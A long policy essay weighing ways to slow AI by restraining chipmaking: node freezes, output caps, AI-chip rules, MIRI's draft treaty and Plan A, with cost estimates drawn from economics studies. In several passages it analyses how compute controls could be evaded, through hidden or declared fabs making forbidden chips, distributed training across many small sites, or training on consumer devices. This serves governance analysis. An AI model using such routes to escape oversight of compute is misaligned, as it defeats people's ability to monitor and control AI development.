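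Huawei is trying to reduce its reliance on EUV lithography. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) describes Huawei's plan, called "Logic Folding", to shorten signal paths and pack circuits more densely. Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The plan shows where a company directs its effort when a government blocks its access to smaller transistors.

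### Why governments are doing the opposite

The dispute over these controls suggests how hard it would be to agree on a general restraint. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop toolmakers from selling or servicing most DUV machines in China and give allies eight months to adopt the same rules. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The Dutch trade minister responded that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML is based, and the European Commission also wants the bill scrapped. In December 2026, Congress was considering whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill.

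The MATCH Act would restrict sales to one rival country. Under a general restraint, the Netherlands would have to restrict ASML's sales to all its customers, and Taiwan and South Korea would have to hold back their most important companies. Governments that resist the MATCH Act seem unlikely to accept a general restraint unless they become far more afraid of AI.

Governments and chipmakers are paying to expand the industry. The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion to support chip factories in the United States. In 2025 the US government also took a stake of about 10% in Intel, so the government would lose money as a shareholder if it froze the industry. China's third national chip fund, created in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In South Korea, Samsung has ordered roughly 20 EUV machines for one new fab, and SK Hynix has committed 11.9 trillion won (about $8.7 billion) to EUV equipment.

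A cap would also make cheating more profitable. Once everyone else stopped adding fabs, a country that kept building them could sell its wafers at very high prices, because logic wafers are a small part of what an AI chip costs. It might gain a military advantage as well. Each government would have to trust the others not to cheat, and would have a reason to prepare in case they did.

*Slowing Moore's Law* gives several reasons to expect China in particular to refuse. Its government depends on economic growth for support, and large chip companies would have enough influence to defend themselves. Chinese leaders also tend to see international agreements as tools of a system stacked against them, and feel entitled to develop as the West did. Branwen wrote this in 2012 and expected many of these attitudes to soften by 2040. Attitudes on chips have probably hardened instead, because Western governments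 have spent years using controls to hold China back. Freezing each company's process node now would leave TSMC at 2 nanometres and SMIC at about 7. China would have to accept its inferior position permanently, or the agreement would have to let it catch up, which would spread the technology the restraint is meant to limit.

### Whether the industry would stay concentrated

*Slowing Moore's Law* argues that if governments restricted the few leading companies, production would be unlikely to move to many smaller ones, because large fabs are much cheaper per chip and gain more experience as they produce more. If the industry did break up, chips would cost more and improve more slowly, so the policy would still achieve its purpose.

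This argument is convincing for companies that have to make a profit, but less so for states. A Chinese fab that throws away 60% of its chips would do badly in an open market, but it can survive if the government wants the remaining 40% badly enough.

How quickly a bottleneck disappears also depends on what it consists of. In July 1993, an explosion shut a Japanese factory that made most of the world's supply (estimates range from 60% to over 90%) of a resin used in packaging memory chips. Within four weeks, the average price of memory on the open market rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte. Yet the industry identified plenty of alternatives within a week, and much of the price rise came from speculation and a shortage that had already begun. EUV is a much stronger bottleneck. Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography but never managed to produce a commercial EUV machine.

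A general restraint would weaken ASML. The company funds its research from sales, and China alone supplied 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If ASML could not sell new machines to anyone, it would have little reason to keep all its specialists, and some might move to whichever country was still hiring. Governments could pay them to stay, as Krueger's plan would pay companies to close. Without such payments, the concentration that made the restraint possible would probably erode while the restraint was in force.

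### Could anyone hide a leading-edge fab?

A country that signed an agreement might still build a fab in secret, but *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that a competitive one probably couldn't stay hidden. Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona needed 24,000 tons of steel reinforcement and one of the largest cranes in the world, which arrived in about 250 truckloads. A fab can have 40 miles of pipes for purified water and draw 55–65 megawatts of electricity. It also depends on specialised suppliers who would notice unusual orders.

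Branwen compares fabs with other illegal production. Drug laboratories stay hidden because they are small and use methods that are often a century old. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas, but when it tried to manufacture 1,000 rifles, it produced one working prototype. Nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer countries than people once feared, and newcomers' bombs have been crude compared with American and Russian ones. Advanced technology seems easier to control than old technology because much of the necessary skill exists only in experienced teams.

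The Shenzhen project counts somewhat against this. NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China’s Project Manhattan?* stresses that China developed the prototype entirely in secret, although the machine fills most of a factory floor. But one prototype that makes no chips is much easier to conceal than a production site with dozens of machines. Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* notes that satellite images had already revealed several large facilities that Huawei had built in Shenzhen. The images did not show exactly what was happening inside them.

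Cheating inside a legal fab would be easier than running a hidden one. Branwen points out that counterfeit electronics usually come from legitimate factories running extra shifts. The DUV machines that make 28-nanometre chips for cars can also make 7-nanometre chips if the fab exposes each layer several times. A country could therefore declare a fab, open it to inspectors and use part of it to make forbidden chips. Inspectors would have to check the wafers and production records as well as the building.

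The amount of cheating needed may also be small. A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 chips the size of Nvidia's A100. A line that processed 1,000 wafers a month, which is tiny for a commercial fab, would produce 24,000 working chips a month at a 40% yield. That is almost as many as OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. The cheater would also need memory and packaging, and a year's production would still be less than 1% of the world's AI compute. It could not compete with today's leading developers, but it might not need to if everyone else had stopped and algorithms had kept improving.

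## What slower chips would cost everyone else

Most chips are not used for advanced AI. Even among leading-edge logic wafers, about 89% in 2024 and 2025 went into something other than the main AI chips, and older fabs mostly supply cars, appliances and machinery. A policy that slows the whole industry would make computing more expensive for everyone who buys these chips. How much they would lose depends on what better chips have been worth to them, and economists disagree widely about that.

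### Putting a value on better chips

Suppose this year's $300 processor is twice as fast as last year's $300 processor. The price tag is the same, but buyers get twice as much for their money, so economists say that the quality-adjusted price has halved. They usually estimate such prices with a hedonic regression, which compares many models at once:

log(price) = effect of the date + effects of speed, memory, power use and other features

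The features account for the differences between models, so the effect of the date shows how the price of an unchanged chip has moved.

In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) fitted this equation to Intel's price lists for desktop processors, using 162 pairs of neighbouring months between 1996 and 2014. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 72% a year from late 1998 to the end of 2001, by 50% a year until early 2004, and by only 3.5% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

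He links the slowdown to manufacturing. Each new node used to halve the silicon that a transistor needed, while the cost of processing a given area of silicon barely rose. A new node every three years therefore cut the cost of a transistor by about 21% a year, and a new node every two years cut it by almost 30%. Then Intel's 10-nanometre process came two years late. If Intel's cost projection for it was right, the delay slowed the yearly fall in the company's transistor costs from 21% to 9.7%. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how a late node affects costs, but Intel's figures deserve some suspicion because the company drastically revised its account of its past costs between 2012 and 2015.

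Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, were more optimistic. They argued that chip technology was still advancing rapidly and that the official US price index for microprocessors may have missed much of the fall in prices. In later work, which Flamm discusses, they estimated that prices fell about 42% a year from 2009 to 2013. At that rate, computing that cost $100 would cost less than $7 five years later, compared with $84 at Flamm's 3.5%.

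The two sides used the same price lists. Byrne and his co-authors described each chip by a single feature, its score on a speed test, and kept only the prices from its first year on sale. They dropped later prices because by 2011 Intel had almost stopped cutting the list prices of older chips. Either it was giving large customers secret discounts, or those chips had become poor value and few people were buying them.

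Flamm objects that a chip's features affect what it costs to make as well as how fast it runs, so estimating prices with an equation that includes only speed can make a change in features look like a fall in price. He built an imaginary market in which quality-adjusted prices fell by $10, but an equation with speed alone gave a fall of $75. He also cites a study by Sawyer and So, who used only first-year prices but included the missing features, and found much slower declines. Flamm's argument seems stronger, but neither side knows what Intel's largest customers actually paid.

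Some of the earlier price falls may not have come from technology. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* points out that Intel dominated the market, so falling prices could partly reflect changes in its profit margins. A node freeze would not take away gains buyers got from competition.

The disagreement extends to whole computers. Money and Banking's *Are We Overestimating Inflation Again* compares official hardware prices, which fell nearly 13% a year over 40 years, with the estimated cost of a floating-point operation, which fell more than 35% a year. The official figure could still be right, because most people don't buy a computer for its floating-point operations.

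### From cheaper chips to economic growth

Growth accounting divides the growth of labour productivity, which is output per hour of work, among its sources:

productivity growth = (IT capital's share of income × growth in IT capital per hour) + (the same for other capital) + gains in workers' skills + growth in efficiency

Better chips raise two terms in this sum. If quality-adjusted computer prices halve and companies spend the same amount, they effectively buy twice as much equipment, so IT capital grows faster. The companies that make chips and computers also become more efficient, which raises the last term.

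Both effects were large in the late 1990s. A growth-accounting paper in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) finds that capital investment added almost a percentage point more to yearly US growth after 1995 than before, and that IT accounted for over half of that increase. The industries that made IT equipment earned less than 5% of national income.

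Byrne and colleagues found that IT was still raising productivity after 2004, but by less than it had from 1995 to 2004. They projected productivity growth of about 1.75% a year, below the long-run average of 2.25%, and saw continuing chip progress as a reason to hope for more. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that IT has supplied more than a third of all productivity improvement since 1974. A third of the projected 1.75% would be about 0.6 percentage points a year.

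A node freeze would cost much less than that. IT includes software and communications equipment, which would keep improving, and companies could still buy more of the existing computers. Growth accounting also traces past growth to its sources without estimating what would have happened if one of them had been missing. A company with no better computers to buy would have spent some of the money on something else useful.

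### Weather forecasts, proteins and oil wells

Thompson and colleagues measured the benefits of computing more directly. They collected records of computing power and performance in five fields, then estimated how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power. The fields were chess, Go and three others with more economic value.

| Field | Gain from ten times as much computing | Variation in performance that computing explains |
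|---|---|---|
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore oil wells | 43 percentage points more wells succeed | 85% |

Improving weather forecasts takes a lot of computing. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into blocks and calculates how they affect one another. Halving the length, width and height of the blocks takes eight times as much computing. Forecasters also run the model many times with slightly different starting conditions, which can multiply the computing by another 50 to 100. The computing power behind US forecasts grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, and the average error of a three-day forecast fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

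The percentages in the last column probably overstate what computing did by itself. Satellites and forecasting methods improved over the same decades, and a regression on two rising trends attributes much of their effect to computing. Thompson and colleagues reply that the link is causal because forecasters test whether a longer calculation gives a better answer before they ask for a bigger machine. They add that the owners of these systems have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Both points are good evidence that computing helps, but they do not establish that it accounts for 94% of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues also credit computing with the new algorithms needed to use the bigger machines.

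The other two estimates are weaker. Of about 200 papers on protein prediction, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing used. Two of them describe versions of AlphaFold, which is itself an AI system, so part of the estimated benefit comes from AI. The oil estimate covers only BP, because two other companies had too little data and Chevron's figures looked unreliable. It also implies that, as the easy oil runs out, BP's success rate would fall by 14 percentage points a year if its computing stopped growing. At that rate BP would soon find no oil, so the estimate can't hold for long.

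Even so, these numbers give a rough idea of how much a node freeze would harm science and industry. Five years into a freeze, a dollar would buy 1.8 to 3.2 times less AI compute than it otherwise would. If supercomputers fell behind by as much, three-day temperature forecasts would be 0.08 to 0.17°F less accurate and protein predictions would score about 2 to 3 points lower. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the United States. If that value fell in proportion to the rise in errors, the loss would be $1–2 billion a year.

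These losses are small because forecasts improve slowly as computing grows, which is also why progress has been so expensive. If a tenfold increase in computing improves a forecast by only a third of a degree, losing a factor of two or three for a few years does little harm. A permanent freeze would do more harm, because it would delay the finer models forecasters want. Models with blocks one kilometre wide would take about 2,000 times as much computing. On a fixed budget, forecasters could afford that in 19 years if price-performance kept growing at the recent 49% a year, but it would take 27 to 46 years under a node freeze.

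### The car shortage of 2021

Unlike a node freeze, a cap on output would limit how many chips people could buy, and the chip shortage of 2021 shows how expensive that can be. In September of that year, the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer cars than planned, about a tenth of their output, and lose $210 billion in sales. The US Commerce Department later cited an estimate that the shortage had cut American economic output by $240 billion, or about 1%.

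The missing chips were cheap, but a carmaker can't sell a car without its brake controller. If an average car contains $500 worth of chips, the missing ones would have cost less than $4 billion, so each dollar of missing chips held up more than $50 of car sales. The true loss was smaller than the lost sales, because many buyers got their cars later and carmakers raised their prices in the meantime.

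The industry shipped a record 1.15 trillion chips in 2021, but there was still a shortage because demand had grown faster than supply. A cap on total output would deliberately create the same situation, and the gap between supply and demand would widen each year.

The Commerce Department surveyed the industry and found that the shortage was worst in older chips, those made at nodes of 40 nanometres and above. The typical buyer's stock of key chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five. AI companies hardly compete for these older chips, so a cap on every fab in the world could stop car factories without reducing AI developers' supply of processors.

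Many products still depend on old processes because, as Flamm explains, newer ones need far more expensive photomasks. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nanometres but $10–18 million at 14 nanometres. A company that needs only a few thousand wafers can't spread that expense over enough chips, so it stays with the older process even though each transistor costs more. When GlobalFoundries, then one of the four companies developing the most advanced logic processes, gave up on 7 nanometres in 2018, it expected two-thirds of the contract chipmaking market in 2022 to be at 12 nanometres or above. Freezing the node would cost customers of these older processes almost nothing, but capping the output of all fabs could cost them a great deal.

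### Who gets outbid

More recently, the scarce component has been memory. As AI companies took more high-bandwidth memory, manufacturers had less capacity left for ordinary memory. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three big memory makers, announced it would stop selling its Crucial brand to consumers so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. The same month Raspberry Pi, which makes small computers for schools, hobbyists and industry, raised the price of its 16-gigabyte model from $120 to $145. In February 2026 the market research firm IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall by about 13% that year and that the average phone would cost 14% more.

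AI companies win these contests partly because a chip's price matters less to them. Doubling the price of a logic wafer adds only about 14% to the cost of an AI chip's components, and the finished chip still sells at a large profit. If memory makes up a fifth of the cost of a cheap phone's parts, doubling its price adds 20% to that cost, and the phone earns its maker very little to begin with. The manufacturer has to raise the phone's price, put in less memory or stop making it.

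*Slowing Moore's Law* warned that a general restraint on chip progress would probably act as a price floor on processing power, at the expense of embedded processors and supplies to poorer countries. Someone buying a $1,000 phone can pay another $50 for memory, but the same increase may leave someone with $100 to spend without a smartphone.

Some buyers outside AI are in a stronger position. A carmaker would pay $50 for a $5 chip if it couldn't finish a car without it. Carmakers ran short in 2021 largely because they had cancelled orders early in the pandemic and chipmakers had given the capacity to other customers. Under a lasting cap, they would sign long-term contracts and get their chips. The worst losses would then fall on products in which chips are a large part of the price, such as cheap phones, PCs and games consoles.

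In the earlier calculation for frozen fab capacity, buyers outside AI could lose 85% of their leading-edge wafers before the cap delays AI at all. Their share falls from 67% to 10% as AI's rises to 90%.

### Would consumers notice?

Krueger argues that consumers would lose little except AI if a decade of progress in AI hardware were reversed, because phones and laptops have barely improved in that time.

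Slower chip progress wouldn't hurt buyers much if they are in no hurry to upgrade, and there is some evidence that they aren't. According to benchmark data that Flamm analysed, processors got 58% faster each year at running single programs in the late 1990s, but only 17% faster each year between 2013 and 2016. Intel's chief executive reported in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five or six years instead of every four.

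Speed gains of 17% a year still make processors almost five times as fast over ten years, and later software comes to depend on the extra speed. Newer nodes also give phones longer battery life. Consumers use many chips they never see, in the data centres that store their photos, process their payments and forecast the weather.

The bigger problem is that Krueger's argument fits a freeze better than the plan he proposes. People who don't mind keeping last year's phone still need a new one when it breaks. Closing the fabs that make AI chips would also stop production of the processors for most new phones and laptops. Older fabs could make slower replacements, but they are busy with their own customers, and designers would have to redesign every chip for the older process. Consumers might do fairly well once the industry had adjusted to technology from 2016, but the adjustment could bring several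 years of shortages like the one in 2021, affecting far more products.

### A price for each restraint

The three kinds of general restraint differ enormously in cost. The estimates below are accurate only to an order of magnitude and assume world output of $120 trillion a year.

The low estimate for a node freeze assumes that buyers outside AI spend $500 billion a year on chips, and that the freeze slows the yearly fall in chip costs from 21% to 9.7%, as Intel's late node did. Those buyers would lose about $67 billion in the first year, twice that in the second, and so on. The high estimate assumes that the freeze removes a third of the 0.6 percentage points that IT adds to yearly growth, a loss of $240 billion in the first year. This estimate is higher because companies often gain more from computers than they pay for them.

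The table's estimate for a cap on all fabs is based on an assumed worldwide shortage as severe as the American one in 2021, which reduced economic output by about 1%. The estimate for a policy that halves chip output is based on assumed losses five times as large, because carmakers lost only about a tenth of their production in 2021.

| Restraint | Yearly cost outside AI | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
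| Frozen node | $67–240 billion, rising by the same amount each year | A delay of weeks to a few months |
| Capped output | About $1.2 trillion once shortages begin | None for about two years |
| Output cut by half | $6 trillion or more | AI compute up to eight months behind after two and a half years |

The last two costs could fall as companies redesigned their products to use fewer chips. They could also be higher, because a cap gets tighter every year and AI companies would take more than their share of the chips that fabs still made.

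### The cost of a month's delay

If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach ten work-years in about 32 months without any restraint. A node freeze would postpone that by 2.4 to 5.3 months. Suppose the freeze lasts three years and the rest of the economy then takes another three to catch up:

total cost = first year's cost × (4.5 during the freeze + 4.5 during the catch-up)

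This gives a total cost of $0.6 trillion to $2.2 trillion. Each month of delay would therefore cost between $110 billion (the low cost divided by the long delay) and $900 billion (the high cost divided by the short delay), or about $14 to $110 for every person on Earth.

Even the top of that range may be too low. Phone makers usually adopt a new node before AI companies do, so a freeze would hurt phone buyers first and might not affect AI chips until near the end of the three years. If the freeze delayed AI by only one month in total, that month of delay would cost $0.6–2.2 trillion.

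The other restraints would delay AI less per dollar. A cap on all fabs could cost $2.4 trillion over two years before it delayed AI at all. Halving chip output would cost about $15 trillion over two and a half years, or nearly $2 trillion for each month that AI compute fell behind. That estimate assumes governments could find a way to stop AI companies from outbidding other chip buyers.

Whether any of these prices is too high depends on what a month of delay is worth. If advanced AI might kill everyone, and each of the 8 billion people alive is valued at $1 million and future generations at nothing, the total at stake is $8,000 trillion. A month that costs $110 billion is then worth buying if it lowers the chance of that outcome by more than about one in 73,000. For a month that costs $900 billion, the threshold is about one in 9,000. Many people who fear AI would accept either price, provided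 that somebody used the month to make AI safer.

People who expect AI to go well would see the delay itself as a further cost. If AI at that level would add 10% to world output, each month of delay would cost another $1 trillion, which is more than even the high estimate of what the node freeze would cost chip buyers.

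## Whether restraining only AI chips would work better

A general restraint would mostly harm people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. Governments could spare them by restricting only the chips that train and run it. Phone makers and carmakers might even gain, because AI companies would leave them more wafers and memory.

A rule aimed at AI could also cause a much longer delay, because it can limit the largest training runs directly. Suppose governments forbid any run larger than today's, while algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Effective compute in the largest runs would then grow threefold a year instead of 15-fold, which slows progress to this share of its usual pace:

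ln 3 ÷ ln 15 = 41%

With a cap on training, AI would take 49 months instead of 20 to reach a one-year time horizon, a delay of 29 months. On the same assumptions, a node freeze would delay that milestone by less than two months. The difference between the two is probably smaller than this, since developers could get around the cap by letting finished models reason for longer. But even a quarter of the 29-month delay would be several times the delay from a node freeze.

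A cap on training can also take effect as soon as inspectors can check it, because it applies to chips that developers already own. A limit on selling AI chips would take about two years to affect AI systems, and a limit on new fabs would take longer.

### Where the law would draw the line

Graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers, so AI chips and gaming cards are similar. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, while its RTX 5080 gaming card has 16. The H100 is also much faster at the low-precision arithmetic that is good enough for AI, and it has fast links that let thousands of chips work on one model. In raw speed, the H100 is probably less than ten times as fast as the best gaming cards.

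A law could set a limit on any of these features. Under the US export rules of October 2023, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The rules control chips that score 4,800 or more. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time scored slightly above the limit, so the company made a slower version for China.

Price is a cruder test of whether a device contains a restricted chip, since old chips get cheaper. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper device cannot contain a new one. One of the blog's readers, who built a home computer from used server parts in 2016, worries that people would eventually lose such machines under the law.

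Readers of Astral Codex Ten also argued over whether any clear line exists. One said that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time. US food regulators, for example, accept an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. Another answered that nobody profits from adding rodent hair, whereas chipmakers would immediately design the most useful chip the limit allowed. Regulators would then have to lower the limit, and after a few rounds it might cover ordinary computers.

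A line between AI chips and other chips seems workable for now, because they differ more clearly in memory and links to other chips than in speed. Governments could also avoid defining AI chips by limiting high-bandwidth memory instead. AI uses nearly all of it, and gaming cards work without it. Designers could switch to ordinary memory, but their chips would spend more time waiting for data.

### MIRI's draft agreement

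The most restrictive detailed proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The halt could last for decades.

The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute, as estimated from OpenAI's reported hardware. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

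These limits are fairly consistent with each other. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak, so 16 of them running at 40% of that speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they could reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so a small group could do a run that legally requires approval without owning enough chips to be subject to inspection.

A larger group could also spread its chips across many sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that new methods let separate clusters train one model while exchanging little data, which makes a large run harder to detect and shut down. About 500 sites with 16 H100s each would together have slightly more computing power than OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. Inspectors might never find the sites, but the group would still have to acquire 8,000 chips. The coalition would therefore track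 chips from the factory onwards, and would look for existing ones through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

The limits would not hold for long if algorithms kept improving. If today's largest runs use 200,000 H100s for 90 days, they take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 600 times the legal limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a legal run could match today's best AI after 5.8 years. A month later, MIRI itself guessed that the compute needed to match existing systems falls 20-fold a year, which would shorten the time to 2.1 years.

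That is why the agreement also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues argue that without this ban, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous and governments would have to monitor those too. They consider such monitoring wrong, even if it were possible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

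The research ban looks like the weakest part of the plan. Half of the innovations that Barnett catalogued would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and the agreement lets anyone own 16 without monitoring. The ban would probably stop companies from spending billions on the banned research, but a few people with a rack of chips would be much harder to catch.

The coalition would not dismantle the chip industry. People could keep using existing AI, and export controls would deny AI chips and the equipment to make them to countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could then break the agreement quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild a dismantled supply chain. They accept this risk to preserve safe uses of AI, and rely on monitoring and governments' willingness to enforce the rules.

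### Plan A and unlimited chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommendation, proposes restraining AI while the world's supply of AI chips grows enormously. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would all have to register with the government and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic information about their training runs and prove which code they were running. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely.

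*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a scenario in which the world's AI compute grows from 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 60 billion in 2034. That is about 2.5-fold a year, the same as the recent rate. The plan instead slows AI by discouraging new algorithms and pausing at certain levels of capability. The reasoning is that a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm once it has leaked.

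This is almost the reverse of a general restraint, and it makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because developers would have a huge stock of chips ready for much larger training runs. Plan A argues in its defence that each government could disable the other's compute, so neither would gain by breaking the deal.

Governments would miss some chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, while in the scenario itself each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. In the scenario, 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's compute in 2029, so 1% would be 2.8 million, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If governments counted chips at the end of 2026 instead, 1% would be 400,000. *Plan A* calculates that a hidden project would need more than ten years to become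 decisive, but that depends on how well governments can slow research.

Both MIRI's agreement and Plan A need outsiders to inspect chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that current rules in the European Union, the United States and China rely on developers to report on their own systems, which does not replace external checks. Chips are easier to verify than most things about AI because few companies can make them.

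The political obstacles are greater. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an alarmed president could not simply order all this. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts decide property claims and the Senate must approve formal treaties. According to Hamamoto, the people who wrote Plan A put the chance of it happening at 3–15%. A worldwide node freeze would face the same obstacles, and far more industries would lobby against it.

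### Training on phones and laptops

If governments control AI chips, someone might try to train AI on ordinary devices. Plan A estimates that one frontier training run would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Astral Codex Ten adds that the largest decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. It starts from the estimate in *I can do it with a distributed heart* that one of Nvidia's most capable chips is equivalent to about 300 top-end iPhones. It assumes that this chip is an H100, that the average phone is a third as fast as a top-end iPhone, that the average computer is a hundredth as fast as an H100, and that the world has 5 billion phones and 1.5 billion computers.

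Phones: 5 billion ÷ 900 = 5.6 million H100-equivalents
Computers: 1.5 billion ÷ 100 = 15 million H100-equivalents

The total is about 20 million, so 5–10% of it would be 1–2 million, or five to ten times the 200,000 H100s assumed for a frontier run. The estimate is therefore about right if the devices run 80–90% slower when linked over home internet connections than they would in a data centre.

The waste would probably be larger. A phone can hold only a tiny part of a large model, home connections are slow, and people switch their devices off. If 99% of the speed were lost, a frontier training run would need nearly every phone and computer on Earth. Ordinary devices are therefore a smaller loophole today than Plan A's figure suggests.

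The loophole will widen as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the share of the world's devices required would fall from 5–10% to 0.2–0.4% after three years, or 12–24 million devices. A company with a popular app could reach that many devices.

Plan A would leave consumer devices alone unless their production seemed on course to reach about twice current levels. Governments might then impose a general restraint by limiting total production and letting manufacturers trade permits. They might instead require consumer chips that cannot train AI, or combine the two approaches by limiting only chips without the new design.

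Alexander expects consumer hardware to reach the trigger in the mid-2030s unless AI causes an economic boom. That date implies growth of about 8% a year. But in the data Flamm analysed, processors got 17% faster each year between 2013 and 2016. At that rate, the computing power sold each year would double in about four and a half years, even if people bought no more devices than they do now.

The trigger is also tied to consumer hardware, which matters less than algorithmic progress. Doubling the computing power of consumer devices halves the share of them needed for a training run, while a single year of threefold algorithmic progress cuts it by two-thirds. Even if governments stopped consumer hardware from improving, algorithmic progress would keep widening the loophole.

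Redesigning the chips would be difficult too. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that a chip cannot block multiplication for AI but allow it for games without monitoring what its owner is doing. Making consumer chips slower at the arithmetic AI uses would be less intrusive, but it could also slow graphics and scientific work.

### Banning new data centres

Some politicians want to stop data centres instead of chips. This is easier to enforce, because big data centres are hard to hide and, as Friedman notes, US states already influence energy and construction. A state could block new sites without a treaty or a definition of an AI chip.

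A worldwide ban would strongly restrain AI once the data centres now under construction opened. If the total power supply stopped growing and chips kept getting more energy-efficient at the rate in Dean's model, AI compute could grow only about 1.2-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold recently. Newer nodes provide some of that efficiency gain, so a node freeze would lower the limit further.

A ban in one state or country would do much less, since developers could build elsewhere. It would also affect the data centres that store photos and process payments, unless the law covered only those built for AI. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking any politician who proposes a ban what it is supposed to lead to. The question is reasonable because a ban prompted by electricity prices or water use might end as soon as developers solved those problems, however capable AI had become.

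### What a general restraint would add

General restraint has one advantage over a rule on AI chips, which is that it slows the improvement of hardware that nobody registers. Alexander warns that once someone can train dangerous AI on the kind of computer a university owns, neither the United States nor China could still be sure that the other was keeping its promises. He thinks that preventing this indefinitely might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth, so Plan A aims to finish its work within a decade or two.

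A node freeze could extend that deadline, and the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a dangerous training run needs $1 billion of hardware today, and governments cannot keep track of anyone who spends less than $100,000. The cost must fall by a factor of 10,000 before the deal fails:

years until the deal fails = ln 10,000 ÷ (ln(yearly gain in price-performance) + ln(yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency))

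The table uses the earlier figures for price-performance, which are 1.49x a year normally and 1.18x to 1.32x under a node freeze.

| Algorithmic progress | Years without a node freeze | Years with a node freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 6.2 | 6.7–7.3 |
| 1.2x a year, under a research ban that some people evade | 16 | 20–26 |
| None | 23 | 33–55 |

A node freeze extends the deal by only 6 to 13 months if algorithms keep improving at their usual pace, but by 10 to 32 years if a research ban works. Slowing ordinary chips is therefore most useful when governments have already stopped AI research, as MIRI's agreement would require.

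Closing fabs altogether would stop anyone from replacing hidden chips, but it would also make those chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be insignificant beside the 60 billion H100-equivalents in Plan A, but if everyone else had given up their chips, as in Krueger's plan, the same project might have the most powerful AI in the world.

General restraint can also require less monitoring of computer users, because inspectors enforcing a node freeze would visit only a few fabs. But a node freeze delays AI by only weeks or months. To stop AI for years, governments would also have to find existing chips, much as they would under a rule on AI chips.

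### Power over the world's computing

One of the most common objections to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan, is that controlling the world's AI chips would give governments too much power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum critique, argues that inspectors would have physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. AI companies could fully guarantee that they don't keep users' conversations on about 100,000 H100-equivalents and partially guarantee it on 100 million, but up to 100 billion would have no guarantee. If businesses and political campaigns depended on AI, a government could read most of their plans.

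According to the critique, Plan A also has no procedure for settling disputes. If China approved a training method that American regulators considered dangerous, the two leaders would bargain and threaten each other, knowing that each could cripple a large part of the other's economy.

Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, replies that chip regulation would resemble ordinary industrial regulation. The United States already requires factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines such as Xanax to register and accept inspections. These rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and the rules have not turned the country into a police state. He guesses that Plan A would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. In January 2026, as part of a policy of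 selling certain chips to China, the US government also adopted rules requiring AI chipmakers to check their customers' identities and have an outside laboratory test their chips, and hardly anyone complained about surveillance.

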